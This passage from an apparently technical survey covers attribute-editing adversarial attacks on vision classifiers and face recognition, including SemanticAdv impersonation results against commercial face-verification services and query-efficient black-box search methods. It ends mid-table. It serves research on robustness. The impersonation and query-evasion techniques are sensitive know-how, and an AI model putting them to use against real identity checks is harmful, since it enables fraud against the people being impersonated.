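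The code that best matches a real photograph may lie outside the region where StyleGAN's directions work well. A code inside that region gives better edits but loses some of the photograph's detail.

### Diffusion models

In DDIM, the version of diffusion that most editors use, the steps that remove the noise involve no randomness. Let $x_t$ be the picture at noise level t, $\epsilon_t$ the network's estimate of the noise in it, and $\alpha_t$ a number that falls from nearly 1 for a clean picture to nearly 0 for pure noise. One step first estimates the clean picture and then puts back slightly less noise:

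$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_t.$$

To edit a real photograph, the editor runs the steps backwards, from the photograph to the noise that would have produced it. An exact reversal from $x_{t-1}$ to $x_t$ would need the noise estimate at $x_t$, which isn't available yet, so inversion uses the estimate at $x_{t-1}$. With small steps, the two estimates are close but not equal. The editor then removes the noise again, changing something along the way.

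An editor called Asyrp makes the change inside the denoising network, which shrinks the picture through successive layers to small feature maps and then expands it again. Asyrp shifts the deepest of these maps, where the features have more to do with age or expression than with individual pixels. It has to learn each shift from example images.

*Self-Attention Decomposition for Training Free Diffusion Editing* (Anand, Vali and colleagues, 2025) avoids that training by computing directions from the weights of a self-attention layer, which relates distant parts of the picture to one another. The directions are the changes to the layer's input that affect its output most. Computing them requires no images and takes 3 seconds, compared with 475 for Asyrp. The method doesn't label the directions, so a person has to look at the results and decide that a direction means "age".

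Across 1,500 edited faces, the average similarity between the original and edited face, as measured by a face-recognition network, was 0.82 for Anand and colleagues' method, 0.75 for Asyrp and 0.68 for the lowest-scoring of five editors. Their method also matched the requested change best on a separate measure, so its lead probably isn't explained by small edits, which can also raise the similarity score.

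Other editors take instructions in words. One of them, Prompt-to-Prompt, uses the network's cross-attention maps, which link each word of a caption to areas of the picture. Keeping the maps while changing "red car" to "blue car" in the caption should recolour the car without changing the street. But the maps locate objects only roughly, and Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that colour changes spread to the surroundings in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*.

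Huang and colleagues tried two editors that follow written instructions, but they had to tune the wording and two strength settings for every photograph. Even then, changing only the starting noise could make an edit fail. They gave no scores for these editors because tuning them for thousands of faces wasn't feasible.

### Reconstruction error and entanglement

Most learned editors alter a picture even when no attribute is changed. The reconstruction error is the difference between $G(x, a_0)$ and $x$, where $a_0$ is the photograph's original attributes. Some of this error comes from compression. A Fader Network, for example, must reproduce 196,608 pixel values from 2,048 numbers. Diffusion editors add a small error because their inversion is inexact. The reversible flow that Yüksel and colleagues used has no reconstruction error.

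An attack can succeed because of reconstruction error alone. If the classifier already gets the reconstruction $G(x, a_0)$ wrong, the glasses added afterwards did not cause the mistake, so a careful study tests the reconstruction first. Similarly, a proof that covers every $G(x, a)$ for $a$ in some range does not necessarily cover the original photograph $x$.

Entanglement often starts in the training data. He and colleagues describe an early editor that represented an attribute as the average difference between the codes of faces with and without it. Adding blond hair always turned men into women, because most blond people in the training photographs were women. A loss that rewards only realistic results cannot correct this, since a blonde woman looks realistic.

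Entanglement may help an attacker, because it gives each setting more ways to cause an error. But it makes test results harder to interpret. If a face matcher fails on an aged face that has also acquired glasses, a tester can't conclude that age caused the failure.

### AttDiff-GAN, a 2026 face editor

Huang and colleagues tried to reduce entanglement by dropping fixed directions. Their editor, AttDiff-GAN, uses an adversarial network to change the features of a face and a diffusion model to generate the image.

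To age a face, the method first inverts the photograph into noise. It then produces a style code for "old", either from random numbers combined with features of the face or from a reference photograph of an older person. A translator network applies the style code to the face's features, and a discriminator compares the result with the features of real old faces. Finally, the diffusion model removes the noise, guided by the edited features. The translator computes a separate shift for each face.

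The table compares editors on the attributes smile, youth and gender. FID measures how much the edited faces, as a group, differ from real ones, so a lower score is better. Accuracy is the share of edited faces in which a classifier detects the requested attribute.

| Editor | What controls the edit | FID | Accuracy (%) | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFGI | StyleGAN direction | 48.66 | 87.13 | 0.083 |
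| StyleRes | StyleGAN direction | 40.79 | 91.46 | 0.055 |
| DiffAE | direction in a diffusion model's code | 34.06 | 91.60 | 3.328 |
| InterGAN | attribute settings | 32.58 | 94.09 | 0.053 |
| VecGAN++ | style code | 31.08 | 92.56 | 0.284 |
| AttDiff-GAN | style code, then diffusion | 27.96 | 96.56 | 4.842 |

AttDiff-GAN has the best averages, but InterGAN did better at making faces older, with 92.63% against 86.58%. The classifier used to compute these figures is right about only 95.0% of real test photographs, so on average it identifies attributes more easily in AttDiff-GAN's faces than in real ones, and the edits may exaggerate those attributes.

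Neither measure shows whether the rest of the face stayed the same. An editor that replaced everyone with a different, realistic, smiling person could do well on both. Huang and colleagues' only evidence that their editor preserves hair, clothing and background is a set of sample pictures, which they say look better than those from the alternatives. They do not report a figure for reconstruction error.

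When they removed the reconstruction loss from training, accuracy fell from 96.56% to 27.65%. They suspect that the editor had drifted towards something like an adversarial attack, making changes that produced the right output from the classifier used in training without giving the face the attribute. An editor trained against a classifier can therefore add adversarial noise to an attack that is supposed to make only visible edits.

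Its speed matters too. Trying a thousand settings on one photograph would take about 80 minutes with AttDiff-GAN and under a minute with InterGAN.

### Gen4Seg, a 2026 editor for objects in scenes

Yin and colleagues built their editor, Gen4Seg, to test semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel with the object it belongs to. Any leakage is a problem in such a test, because an edit that shifts an object's outline makes the old pixel labels wrong. But those labels also provide the editor with an exact mask of each object without extra work.

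To recolour a train, Gen4Seg uses one model to caption the photograph and a language model to change only the colour word in the caption. It inverts the photograph into noise in 50 steps and then removes the noise twice, once with the old caption and once with the new one. It copies feature maps and self-attention maps from the first run into the second to preserve the layout. At each step it also adjusts the second run so that attention to the new colour word falls inside the train's mask, and overwrites everything outside the mask with the first run's values. ControlNet, an add-on network, keeps the result consistent with the original segmentation labels. To change an object's size or position, Gen4Seg moves the object's pixels directly and uses a diffusion model only to fill the gap left behind.

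Gen4Seg preserves an object's structure better than Prompt-to-Prompt when editing its material, scoring 0.004 against 0.038 on a measure of structural change. Much of the improvement comes from the overwriting step, which alone reduced structural change from 0.052 to 0.010 in a separate test. Making the requested change was harder. With every component in use, 26% of the edited pictures still matched the old caption at least as well as the new one, as measured by a model that compares pictures with text.

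Yin and colleagues also measured how much reconstruction error lowers segmentation accuracy. They ran 13 segmentation models on photographs from Pascal VOC, a standard collection, and scored the overlap between predicted and true regions out of 100. The average was 84.43 on the originals, 83.19 on reconstructions with no edit, 80.47 after colour changes and 60.04 after material changes. Reconstruction accounts for nearly a third of the drop for recoloured pictures, so its effect is negligible, as Yin and colleagues describe it, only for material changes. Their robustness score avoids the problem by comparing edited pictures with reconstructions instead of originals.

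Attributes are still entangled, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that changing an object's material to wood may also turn it brown. That can't explain much of the 23-point drop for materials, since changing colour alone causes a drop of under 3 points. The captions are a bigger concern, because one sample edit turns an airplane into a wooden airplane model, which people might no longer label "airplane".

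The diffusion model also damaged fine facial details, so Yin and colleagues removed pictures of people and animals facing the camera. Its night scenes were less realistic than those made by an older method.

To clean up the remaining faults, a filter ignores any pixel where a reference segmentation model's error is more than twice, or less than half, the average for that class. A pixel that a model mislabels usually has an error far above average, so the filter probably discards many genuine failures along with the faulty pixels. The drop for materials was measured after this filtering.

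## Searching for attribute edits with gradients

An attacker who has a copy of the target classifier can feed the editor's images into it, so that the attribute settings determine the classifier's scores. If both the editor and the classifier are differentiable, standard software can calculate how a small change to each setting would change the scores. The attacker moves the settings slightly in the most damaging direction, generates a new image, and repeats.

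Let L be a loss that falls as the attack gets closer to success, such as the margin. One step of the search is

$$a \;\leftarrow\; \mathrm{clip}_A\big(a - \eta\, J^{\top} g\big).$$

Here g is the gradient of L with respect to the pixels of the edited picture, J is the matrix of how much each pixel changes with each attribute, η is the step size, and $\mathrm{clip}_A$ moves any setting outside the attribute range to the nearest allowed value. The weights of both networks stay fixed. A pixel attack would use g directly, but multiplying by $J^{\top}$ discards the changes that no attribute can produce. For a 224 by 224 picture and five attributes, g has 150,528 entries and $J^{\top} g$ has five.

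Suppose glasses and age both start at 0, and the margin falls by 0.6 per unit of glasses and rises by 0.2 per unit of age. With a step size of 0.5, the first step sets glasses to 0.3 and age to −0.1, which makes the face slightly younger. The attacker then has to recompute the gradient, because it is accurate only for small changes. For the same reason, the search can get stuck at a setting that no small change improves, even if a distant setting would fool the classifier.

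### Ten facial attributes and a gender classifier

Joshi and colleagues used this scheme against a small network that predicts gender from faces in CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. Their paper gives the network's accuracy on unaltered faces as 99.7% in one place and 95.6% in another.

They adapted their loss from the Carlini-Wagner pixel attack. In terms of the margin m, it is

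$$L(a) = \max\big(0,\; m(G(x,a))\big),$$

which reaches zero when another class draws level with the right one. The formula printed in the paper has the two scores the other way round. That version would be zero for every correctly classified face before the search began, so it is presumably a slip. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Convert the current settings into the form that the editor expects. A Fader Network, for example, takes each attribute as a pair of numbers, (1 − a, a). This step also keeps the settings in range, from −3 to 3 for Fader Networks and from −1 to 1 for AttGAN.
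2. Generate the edited face, classify it and compute the loss.
3. Pass the gradient back through the classifier and the editor, and update the settings with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each setting.
4. Generate the face again. If the classifier's answer now differs from its answer on the original, stop and return the face. Otherwise go back to the first step, up to a maximum number of rounds.

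The range for Fader Networks is generous, since their training labels were only 0 and 1.

The attack has four versions. The first uses a Fader Network that edits a single attribute, the second uses one trained on three attributes at once, the third chains single-attribute Fader Networks and optimises all their settings together, and the fourth uses AttGAN. For comparison, Joshi and colleagues tried ten random settings per face and kept the most damaging one. The table gives the classifier's percentage accuracy on 500 test faces.

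| Editor | Attributes | Gradient search | Worst of ten random settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fader, single | glasses | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Fader, single | age | 35.0 | 96.0 |
| Fader, single | nose shape | 14.0 | 90.0 |
| Fader, three at once | glasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0 | 89.0 |
| Fader, three at once | age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0 | 81.0 |
| Fader, three at once | glasses, age, smile | 3.0 | 87.0 |
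| Fader, chained | glasses, age, nose shape | 18.0 | 55.6 |
| Fader, chained | age, nose shape, eye shape | 20.0 | 93.0 |
| AttGAN | five attributes | 70.4 | 32.8 |
| AttGAN | the same five and eyebrows | 39.4 | 40.4 |

With Fader Networks, a gradient search finds harmful edits that random guessing misses, and editing three attributes lowers a classifier's accuracy more than editing one. A second classifier, which predicts age, showed the same pattern. Its accuracy was 48% to 70% under single-attribute attacks and 7% to 28% when a single network edited three attributes.

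Changing nose shape alone reduced the gender classifier's accuracy to 14%, but changing glasses, age and nose shape in a chain reduced it only to 18%. A perfect search would do at least about as well with all three attributes as with one, since it could leave the other two unchanged. The gradient search must therefore have missed some edits that fool the classifier.

The gradient search missed many more harmful edits with AttGAN. With five attributes, ten random guesses reduced accuracy to 32.8%, while the gradient search reduced it only to 70.4%. So for at least 37% of the faces, random guessing found a harmful edit and the gradient search found none. This undermines the paper's claim that adding eyebrows made the AttGAN attack about 30 points stronger, since under random guessing it made the attack slightly weaker.

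Joshi and colleagues also take the random results as evidence that the classifier tolerates the editors' reconstruction error. This is convincing for most of the Fader Networks, because accuracy stayed above 80% even with the worst of ten settings. The exception is the chain of glasses, age and nose shape, where accuracy was 55.6%. Chaining blurs the pictures, which may have caused some of the misclassifications.

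The classifier still correctly labelled some edited faces that had severe artefacts, which led Joshi and colleagues to ask whether requiring edits to look natural is itself a strong defence. They also trained AttGAN on street photographs labelled by time of day, and show examples in which editing the lighting makes the classifier mistake cars for trucks or traffic signs, but they give no success rate.

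### Number of attributes and nonlinearity

To study the number of attributes separately from the quirks of face editors, Joshi and colleagues built an artificial test. They shrank ten handwritten digits to 10 by 10 pixels, made 500 noisy copies, and trained a small network to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Two formulas took the place of the editor:

$$x + UU^{\top}\delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad U\,\mathrm{diag}(\delta)\,U^{\top}x.$$

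The k columns of U are perpendicular directions in pixel space that serve as proxies for attributes, and δ holds the attacker's settings. The first formula adds some of each direction to the picture. The second rescales the amount of each direction already in the picture.

With both formulas, accuracy under attack fell as k rose. The additive formula produced the stronger attack at every k. Adding a rectifier, which replaces negative values with zero, after either formula weakened the attack. Joshi and colleagues conclude that more nonlinear editors produce weaker attacks, a result they call somewhat surprising.

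There is little evidence for that conclusion. For any given picture, the second formula is also linear in the settings δ, so nonlinearity can't explain why it is weaker. It is more likely weaker because it can only rescale what is already there. The rectifier is nonlinear, but it also blocks the gradient wherever it outputs zero, so it may have made harmful edits harder to find rather than rarer.

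Their theorem covers an even simpler case. Pictures from two classes follow normal distributions with means θ and −θ and standard deviation σ. The classifier is linear, with a weight vector w of length 1. The attacker uses the additive formula and may not change any pixel by more than ε. If c = w · θ is the distance from a class's mean to the decision boundary, the error rate under attack is at most

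$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(c - k\,N\,W\,\varepsilon)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \text{provided that } k\,N\,W\,\varepsilon \le c.$$

W is the classifier's largest sensitivity to any one attribute direction, and N limits how far the attributes can move in total per unit of pixel change. With c = 3, σ = 1 and NWε held at 0.2, the bound is 2% for one attribute, 14% for five and 61% for ten.

An upper bound like this limits what an attacker with few attributes can achieve. It doesn't prove that more attributes do more damage, because the true error could stay well below the bound. The bound also still depends on image size, since N is √d for a single attribute that brightens all d pixels equally. The factor k can be dropped, because the proof already shows that the attribute changes sum to at most Nε.

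### Matching one person's face to another's

Qiu and colleagues set themselves a harder task. Their attack, SemanticAdv, edits a photograph of one person until a face-recognition system accepts it as a particular other person. The editor is StarGAN. In the simplest form of the attack, the search blends the photograph's own attributes c with a list $c_{\mathrm{new}}$ in which one attribute is different:

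$$G\big(x,\; \alpha c + (1-\alpha)\,c_{\mathrm{new}}\big), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The attacker controls only α, which might gradually turn black hair blond. Against four recognition networks, the attack succeeded for 0.08% to 0.31% of the pairs of people.

SemanticAdv blends inside the generator instead. The first half of the generator, the encoder, turns the photograph and the attributes into a feature map, and the second half, the decoder, turns that map into a picture. The attack runs the encoder twice, with the old attributes and with the new ones, and mixes the two maps:

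$$F = \beta \odot \mathrm{Enc}(x, c) + (1-\beta)\odot \mathrm{Enc}(x, c_{\mathrm{new}}).$$

β is a tensor, an array of numbers with the same shape as the feature map, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Each entry of β has its own value between 0 and 1, so the edit can be nearly complete in one feature at one position and barely begun in the next. Because StarGAN doesn't reproduce photographs exactly, the attack first looks for a slightly different input whose reconstruction matches the photograph, and encodes that.

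The loss has two terms:

$$\max(\kappa, D) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{neighbours } p,q} \|\beta_p - \beta_q\|_2^2.$$

D is the distance between the embeddings of the edited face and the person to be impersonated, and the system declares a match when D falls below κ. Below that threshold the first term is constant, so reducing D further brings no benefit. The second term penalises differences in β between neighbouring positions, which favours smooth edits over speckled ones.

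β can be very large. Qiu and colleagues also applied the method to street scenes, where it has 262,144 entries for a picture of 196,608 pixel values, and this size is the basis of an objection that the result is no longer an attribute edit.

The main experiment used photographs of 1,280 people from CelebA, each paired with a target identity. Every photograph was edited in 17 ways, one per attribute, mostly changes of expression or hair colour. The table shows the results, in per cent, for a 101-layer network. A stricter system allows fewer false matches, so it requires a smaller distance for a match.

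| False-match rate | Largest distance that counts as a match | Accuracy without attack | Average success over 17 attributes | Pairs for which all 17 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.24 | 98.78 | 99.29 | 93.98 |
| 0.03 | 1.05 | 97.97 | 97.35 | 79.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 92.80 | 76.64 | 19.84 |

Qiu and colleagues also report 100% success at all three thresholds, but that figure counts a pair as broken if any one of the 17 edits works. The average success rates are more informative. By that measure, a strict threshold helps the defender, though it lowers this network's accuracy without attack by six points. Networks trained with a different loss, based on the angle between embeddings, were almost as accurate without attack but easier to attack, with average success rates of 91% and 96% at the strictest threshold.

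Editing the named attribute contributes very little to the attack's success. When Qiu and colleagues tested the ordinary StarGAN edits, with no search over β, none of the 17 succeeded for more than 0.31% of pairs at the loosest threshold, and none succeeded for any pair at the stricter ones. They credit the attack's success to the adversarial changes that the blending adds.

Joshi and colleagues succeeded by changing attribute settings alone, but their task was much easier. Their classifier had two classes, so the attacker only had to flip the answer, whereas SemanticAdv has to make a face match one particular other person. Their settings could also go far beyond the training labels, while α in SemanticAdv can't go beyond the full edit.

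At the 0.01% threshold, edits that open the mouth slightly or arch the eyebrows succeeded less than half the time, while the pale-skin and glasses edits lost much less of their effect. Qiu and colleagues infer that recognition networks are more robust to local shapes than to colours. The difference could also come from the design of the attack, because β has an effect only where the two feature maps differ, and an edit to the whole skin probably makes them differ in many more places than an edit to the mouth.

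### Transfer to systems the attacker cannot inspect

Without the target model's weights, an attacker can't compute its gradients. One way round this is transfer: the attacker makes the adversarial picture with a stand-in model and hopes that the target makes the same mistake. (An attacker who can send the target many trial pictures has other options.)

Transfer between the four networks depended almost entirely on how close the attack brought a picture to the person being impersonated. When Qiu and colleagues made and tested pictures at the 0.1% threshold, between 2% and 24% of them fooled another network. When they made pictures on the two networks trained with the ordinary loss at the stricter 0.01% threshold and tested them at 0.1%, between 62% and 89% did. A picture within a distance of about 0.6 of the target on one network can be much farther away on another and still count as a match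 at the 0.1% threshold. But when the second network also used the 0.01% threshold, at most 0.5% of the pictures transferred.

Qiu and colleagues then searched for pictures within a distance of 0.30 on their own network and submitted them to three commercial services without any trial queries. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each service accepted as the same person, with the service's false-match rate in brackets. Azure published no such rates, so the researchers counted a match when Azure gave a likelihood above 0.5.

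| Pictures submitted | Face++ (0.1%) | Face++ (0.01%) | AliYun (0.1%) | AliYun (0.01%) | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.04 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| StarGAN edit only | 4.21 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Carlini-Wagner noise | 37.24 | 20.41 | 18.00 | 9.50 | 3.09 |
| StarGAN edit, then noise | 47.45 | 26.02 | 20.00 | 8.50 | 5.56 |
| Pixel attack designed to transfer | 56.12 | 33.67 | 30.00 | 18.00 | 12.04 |
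| SemanticAdv | 67.69 | 48.21 | 36.50 | 19.50 | 15.63 |

The 67.69% success rate on Face++ shows that a stranger's edited photograph could pass a commercial face check of the time without the attacker knowing anything about the model behind it. SemanticAdv's lead over the strongest pixel attack was 12 to 15 points on Face++, but only 1.5 points on AliYun at its strict setting. How closely the picture matched on the attacker's own network mattered more than the choice of attack. SemanticAdv pictures that only just met the 0.1% threshold on that network fooled Face++ in 20% of cases.

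### Defences and the user study

Qiu and colleagues tested three filters that often remove pixel noise: JPEG compression, blurring and reducing the number of colour levels. SemanticAdv's changes survived these filters better than the noise from Carlini-Wagner, an ordinary pixel attack. This doesn't prove that the changes are free of noise.

The other two defence tests are weaker evidence. One defence is meant to detect adversarial faces by checking whether the neurons that respond to facial attributes are consistent with the rest of the network. When tuned to wrongly flag 10% of unaltered faces, it flagged 8% of SemanticAdv's faces and 12% of those with Carlini-Wagner noise, so it was close to useless against both.

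In the remaining test, a pixel-trained network kept 46.7% accuracy under projected gradient descent but only 10% under SemanticAdv. The network only had to distinguish ten people, though, and every accuracy in the experiment is a multiple of 1/30, which suggests a test set of about 30 pictures, of which 10% would be three.

In the user study, 77 people made 2,620 judgements. Each time, they saw an original and an adversarial picture for two seconds and picked the one that looked more reasonable. If they couldn't tell the difference, they would pick the adversarial picture half the time. They picked SemanticAdv's pictures 45.4% of the time when the attack targeted the 0.1% threshold, and 39.1% when it targeted the distance of 0.30 used against the commercial services. They picked pictures with Carlini-Wagner noise at that distance 30.3% of the time. The attacks most likely to transfer were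 therefore also easier to notice. Nobody asked the participants whether the edited face still belonged to the same person, which determines whether a match is a mistake.

### Attributes learned inside a diffusion model

Diffusion models make sharper pictures than StarGAN, but early attacks based on them left visible blemishes. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SemDiff*, attribute the blemishes to when those attacks intervene. Early methods such as AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser alter the partly denoised picture in a direction that makes the classifier more likely to be wrong. In the early denoising steps, the picture is mostly noise and the classifier's gradient on it is unreliable, so these attacks act mainly in the late steps. By then the picture's content has largely settled, and the attacks can change only fine detail.

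SemDiff alters the deepest feature map of the denoising network, as the Asyrp editor does. It starts from random noise, so it generates a new adversarial face instead of editing a given photograph. This suits an attacker who has no photographs, but it can't directly disguise a picture of a particular person.

For each attribute i, a small network $F_i$ learns how to shift the feature map $h_t$ at noise level t. The total shift is a weighted sum over the attributes:

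$$\Delta h_t = \sum_i w_{i,t}\, F_i(h_t, t).$$

In the denoising step, the shift affects only the estimate of the clean picture, $\hat{x}_0$. The part that adds noise back uses the original features, because changes to both parts would largely cancel out.

Each $F_i$ learns its attribute from words, with the help of CLIP, a pair of networks that place pictures and written descriptions in a common space. To teach it smiling, the training takes the difference ΔT between CLIP's codes for "smiling face" and "face", and the difference ΔI between its codes for the edited and unedited pictures. It then minimises

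$$1 - \frac{\Delta I \cdot \Delta T}{\|\Delta I\|\,\|\Delta T\|} \;+\; \lambda\,\big|\hat{x}_0^{\,\mathrm{edit}} - \hat{x}_0\big|.$$

The first part is zero when the picture changes in the same direction as the description. The second part discourages other changes.

Training also includes a loss from the target model, which rewards $F_i$ for pushing the classifier towards a chosen wrong answer. $F_i$ therefore learns to produce a smile that this particular classifier tends to get wrong, which may differ from an ordinary smile. In 2026, Huang and colleagues suspected that their face editor had drifted towards adversarial changes when it had to satisfy a classifier without a reconstruction loss. A similar drift could happen here because fooling a classifier is an explicit goal, though the penalty on other changes should limit it.

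After training, the attack optimises the weights $w_{i,t}$ of several attributes together, with a penalty on large weights. Fooling the classifier with a single attribute often requires a weight so large that the picture changes too much. If four attributes each lower the margin equally per unit of weight, each needs only a quarter of the weight that one would need alone. A second classifier checks that the edited picture still looks like its original class.

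That check matters because Dai and colleagues deliberately chose attributes related to the class. Against a gender classifier, they used bushy eyebrows and a strong jawline. People also judge gender by these features, so a large enough edit changes a viewer's answer. The penalty on the weights makes this less likely, but the second classifier is a poor substitute for a viewer because it may make the same mistakes as the target.

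Dai and colleagues tested SemDiff on four tasks with celebrity faces, animal faces and ImageNet photographs. They report that it succeeds more often and makes less noticeable changes than existing methods, and that it also gets past detectors, input filters and adversarial training.

### The memory cost of many denoising steps

At each step, SemDiff gives the classifier $\hat{x}_0$, an estimate of the finished image, so the gradient needs to pass back through only one run of the denoising network. But an edit that fools the classifier on this estimate may fail on the finished image. An attack that computes its loss on the finished image avoids this problem, but it has to pass the gradient back through every denoising step. Ordinary backpropagation stores each step's intermediate results, so its memory use grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

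Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, avoid storing the steps by making each one exactly reversible, which an ordinary DDIM step is not. Their method carries two copies of the latent code, u and v, and updates them in turn:

$$u' = r\,u + q\,\epsilon(v), \qquad v' = r\,v + q\,\epsilon(u').$$

Here ε is the network's noise estimate, and r and q are fixed numbers for the step. Given u′ and v′, one can compute ε(u′) and solve the second equation for v, then compute ε(v) and solve the first for u. The backward pass can therefore rebuild each earlier state as needed. A further reversible step mixes the two copies. Peak memory fell from 37.9 GB to 13.1 GB, while the average success rate barely changed, from 67.1% to 67.3%. The method takes more computation, since every step runs the network once for each copy and the backward pass repeats those runs.

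IDATA changes the latent code, 20 noise levels away from the clean picture, in whatever way best fools a stand-in classifier, rather than editing a named attribute. The memory saving doesn't depend on that choice, so an attack that optimises attribute weights through the whole denoising process could use it too.

Pan and colleagues split the latent code into coarse and fine parts and alter only the coarse part to keep the changes inconspicuous. They argue that coarse changes also transfer better, because different classifiers rely on the same overall shapes. Their own test does not support this, since average success fell from 67.3% to 65.0% with the restriction. The restriction did make the changes less visible, lowering a standard measure of visible difference from 0.159 to 0.138.

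On a thousand ImageNet-style photographs, with an ordinary 50-layer network as the stand-in, IDATA fooled ten other classifiers 62.7% of the time on average. The best earlier diffusion attacks in the comparison reached 60.9%. The classifiers get about 11% of the unaltered photographs wrong. The difference between the attacks was larger after DiffPure used a diffusion model to clean the pictures. This lowered IDATA's success rate by 6.8 points, compared with 12.4 points for the next most resistant attack and 52.4 points for one that adds pixel noise.

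## Searching without access to gradients

An attacker who can't see the target model's weights can often still submit edited pictures, each counting as one query, and see the model's output. Some services return a score for each class, while others return only the top label. Queries cost money, and thousands of similar faces from one account might look suspicious, so a good search uses few queries. SemanticAdv needed no queries because it relied on transfer from another model.

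### Grids and random settings

With one or two attributes, the attacker can try every combination of levels. Ten levels of brightness and ten of contrast make 100 pictures. Each further attribute with ten levels multiplies the number by ten, so a grid over six attributes has a million pictures. Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, give a price of \$0.001 per query for Clarifai, a commercial recognition service, so querying the full grid would cost \$1,000 per photograph. Making the pictures would take about 15 hours even with InterGAN, the fastest face editor in Huang and colleagues' comparison.

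The number of tries random search needs depends on how common harmful settings are. If a share p of the attribute range fools the model, n random tries find a harmful setting with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, however many attributes there are. When p is 1%, 300 tries succeed 95% of the time. That is why random guessing worked so well for Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shifts. But p can shrink quickly if only a particular combination of settings is harmful. If each of six attributes has to fall within a particular tenth of its range, p is one in a million, and a 95% chance of success takes about three million tries.

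Na and colleagues tried random search in a much larger space. They generated faces from random StyleGAN codes and submitted them to a network that recognises 307 people. The first 1,000 faces included matches for 183 of those people, and 80,000 faces included matches for 305. A random face that matches somebody may actually look like that person, so it isn't necessarily an adversarial example. But an attacker who has no photograph of the person can use it as a starting point.

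### Estimating a direction from scores

An attacker who can see the model's scores can tell whether an edit has brought the model closer to a mistake, even when its answer hasn't changed. With six attributes, the attacker can estimate the whole gradient from seven queries, one at the current settings and one after a small change to each attribute. Twenty steps of this search take 140 queries, compared with a million for the grid.

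A latent code has thousands of entries, so testing them one by one costs too much. The attacker can instead change all the entries at once in a few random directions $u_1, \dots, u_q$ and compute

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{k=1}^{q} \frac{S(z+\eta u_k)-S(z)}{\eta}\,u_k.$$

Here z is the latent code, η is a small number and S is the score the attacker wants to raise. The sum gives positive weight to directions that raise S and negative weight to those that lower it, so on average it points along the true gradient. Any single estimate is rough. With 30 directions in a space of 3,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is only about 0.1, where 1 would be a perfect match, but small steps along the estimate still tend to raise S.

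Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, use this estimate inside a diffusion model. The attack inverts a photograph through the last five of 20 noise levels and then denoises it. At the start, and after each of the five denoising steps, it uses up to 60 queries to move the latent code in a direction that raises the log-probability of the strongest wrong class. The attack therefore uses at most 6 × 60 = 360 queries per photograph.

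The denoising works against this search. It follows a text prompt that names the true class, so each step pulls the picture back towards that class. Chen and colleagues therefore steer the prompt as well, in either of two ways. Rival guidance adds a pull towards the class that is currently in second place:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\varnothing} + w\,(\epsilon_{\mathrm{true}} - \epsilon_{\varnothing}) + s\,(\epsilon_{\mathrm{rival}} - \epsilon_{\varnothing}).$$

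The three ε terms are the network's noise estimates with no prompt, with the true class as the prompt, and with the rival class as the prompt. The values w and s set the strength of each pull. Identifying the rival takes one extra query per step. Prompt search instead uses the same random-direction estimate to look for a small change to the numbers that encode the original prompt, which takes 61 extra queries per step.

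The table gives the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers under the strongest general version of the attack. FID again measures how far the pictures, as a group, are from real ones.

| Attack | Queries per picture, at most | Accuracy (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 89.4 | 57.8 |
| Best transfer attack | 0 | 17.7 | 72.0 |
| Latent search | 360 | 21.3 | 59.4 |
| Latent search, strong rival guidance | 365 | 11.7 | 67.5 |
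| Latent search, prompt search | 665 | 15.4 | 60.1 |
| Latent search, double budget | 720 | 12.1 | 59.6 |
| Double budget, strong rival guidance | 725 | 6.1 | 67.4 |

The plain latent search made the classifiers mislabel at least 76% of the pictures they had originally got right with 360 queries, and at least 86% with 720. For this version, spending queries on the latent code worked better than spending a similar number on prompt search. Rival guidance is effective and uses few resources, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can add features of the competing class. A cat given a lynx's ears may no longer clearly be a cat, and FID doesn't detect that.

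The attack moves the latent code freely instead of editing named attributes. This movement accounts for most of its strength and alone reduced a 50-layer network to 20.8% accuracy, compared with 67.9% for prompt search alone and 85.2% for rival guidance alone. In the sample pictures, the attack mostly changes fine textures, such as a number plate or the ground. An attacker could use the same estimate to adjust a handful of attribute settings, where 60 queries would give a far more accurate direction.

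### Walking along the decision boundary

If the service returns only a label, a small edit usually leaves that label unchanged and the attacker learns almost nothing. Near the decision boundary, however, even a very small edit can change the label, so label-only attacks find this boundary and stay close to it.

Latent-HSJA, the attack by Na and colleagues, takes an existing method called HopSkipJump and runs it on StyleGAN2 codes instead of pixels. To make one person's photograph pass for another's, it looks for the code w closest to the source person's code $w_{\mathrm{src}}$ that still gets the target person's label:

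$$\min_w \|w - w_{\mathrm{src}}\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\mathrm{Gen}(w)) = \text{target}.$$

1. Encode a photograph of each person and start at the target's code.
2. Move along the straight line towards the source's code and find where the label changes, halving the interval with each query. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length.
3. Make many small random moves from that point. Count a move as +1 if the picture keeps the target's label and −1 if it doesn't, and average the moves with these weights. The result points into the target's region.
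4. Take a step in that direction, then return to the second stage, which usually ends closer to the source than before.

Na and colleagues report a success rate of 100%, which is guaranteed because the attack starts with a picture that has the target's label and only accepts pictures that keep it. A more useful measure is how much the final face looks like the source person. The table shows face similarity scores, where higher is better, on the network that recognises 307 people.

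| Queries | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
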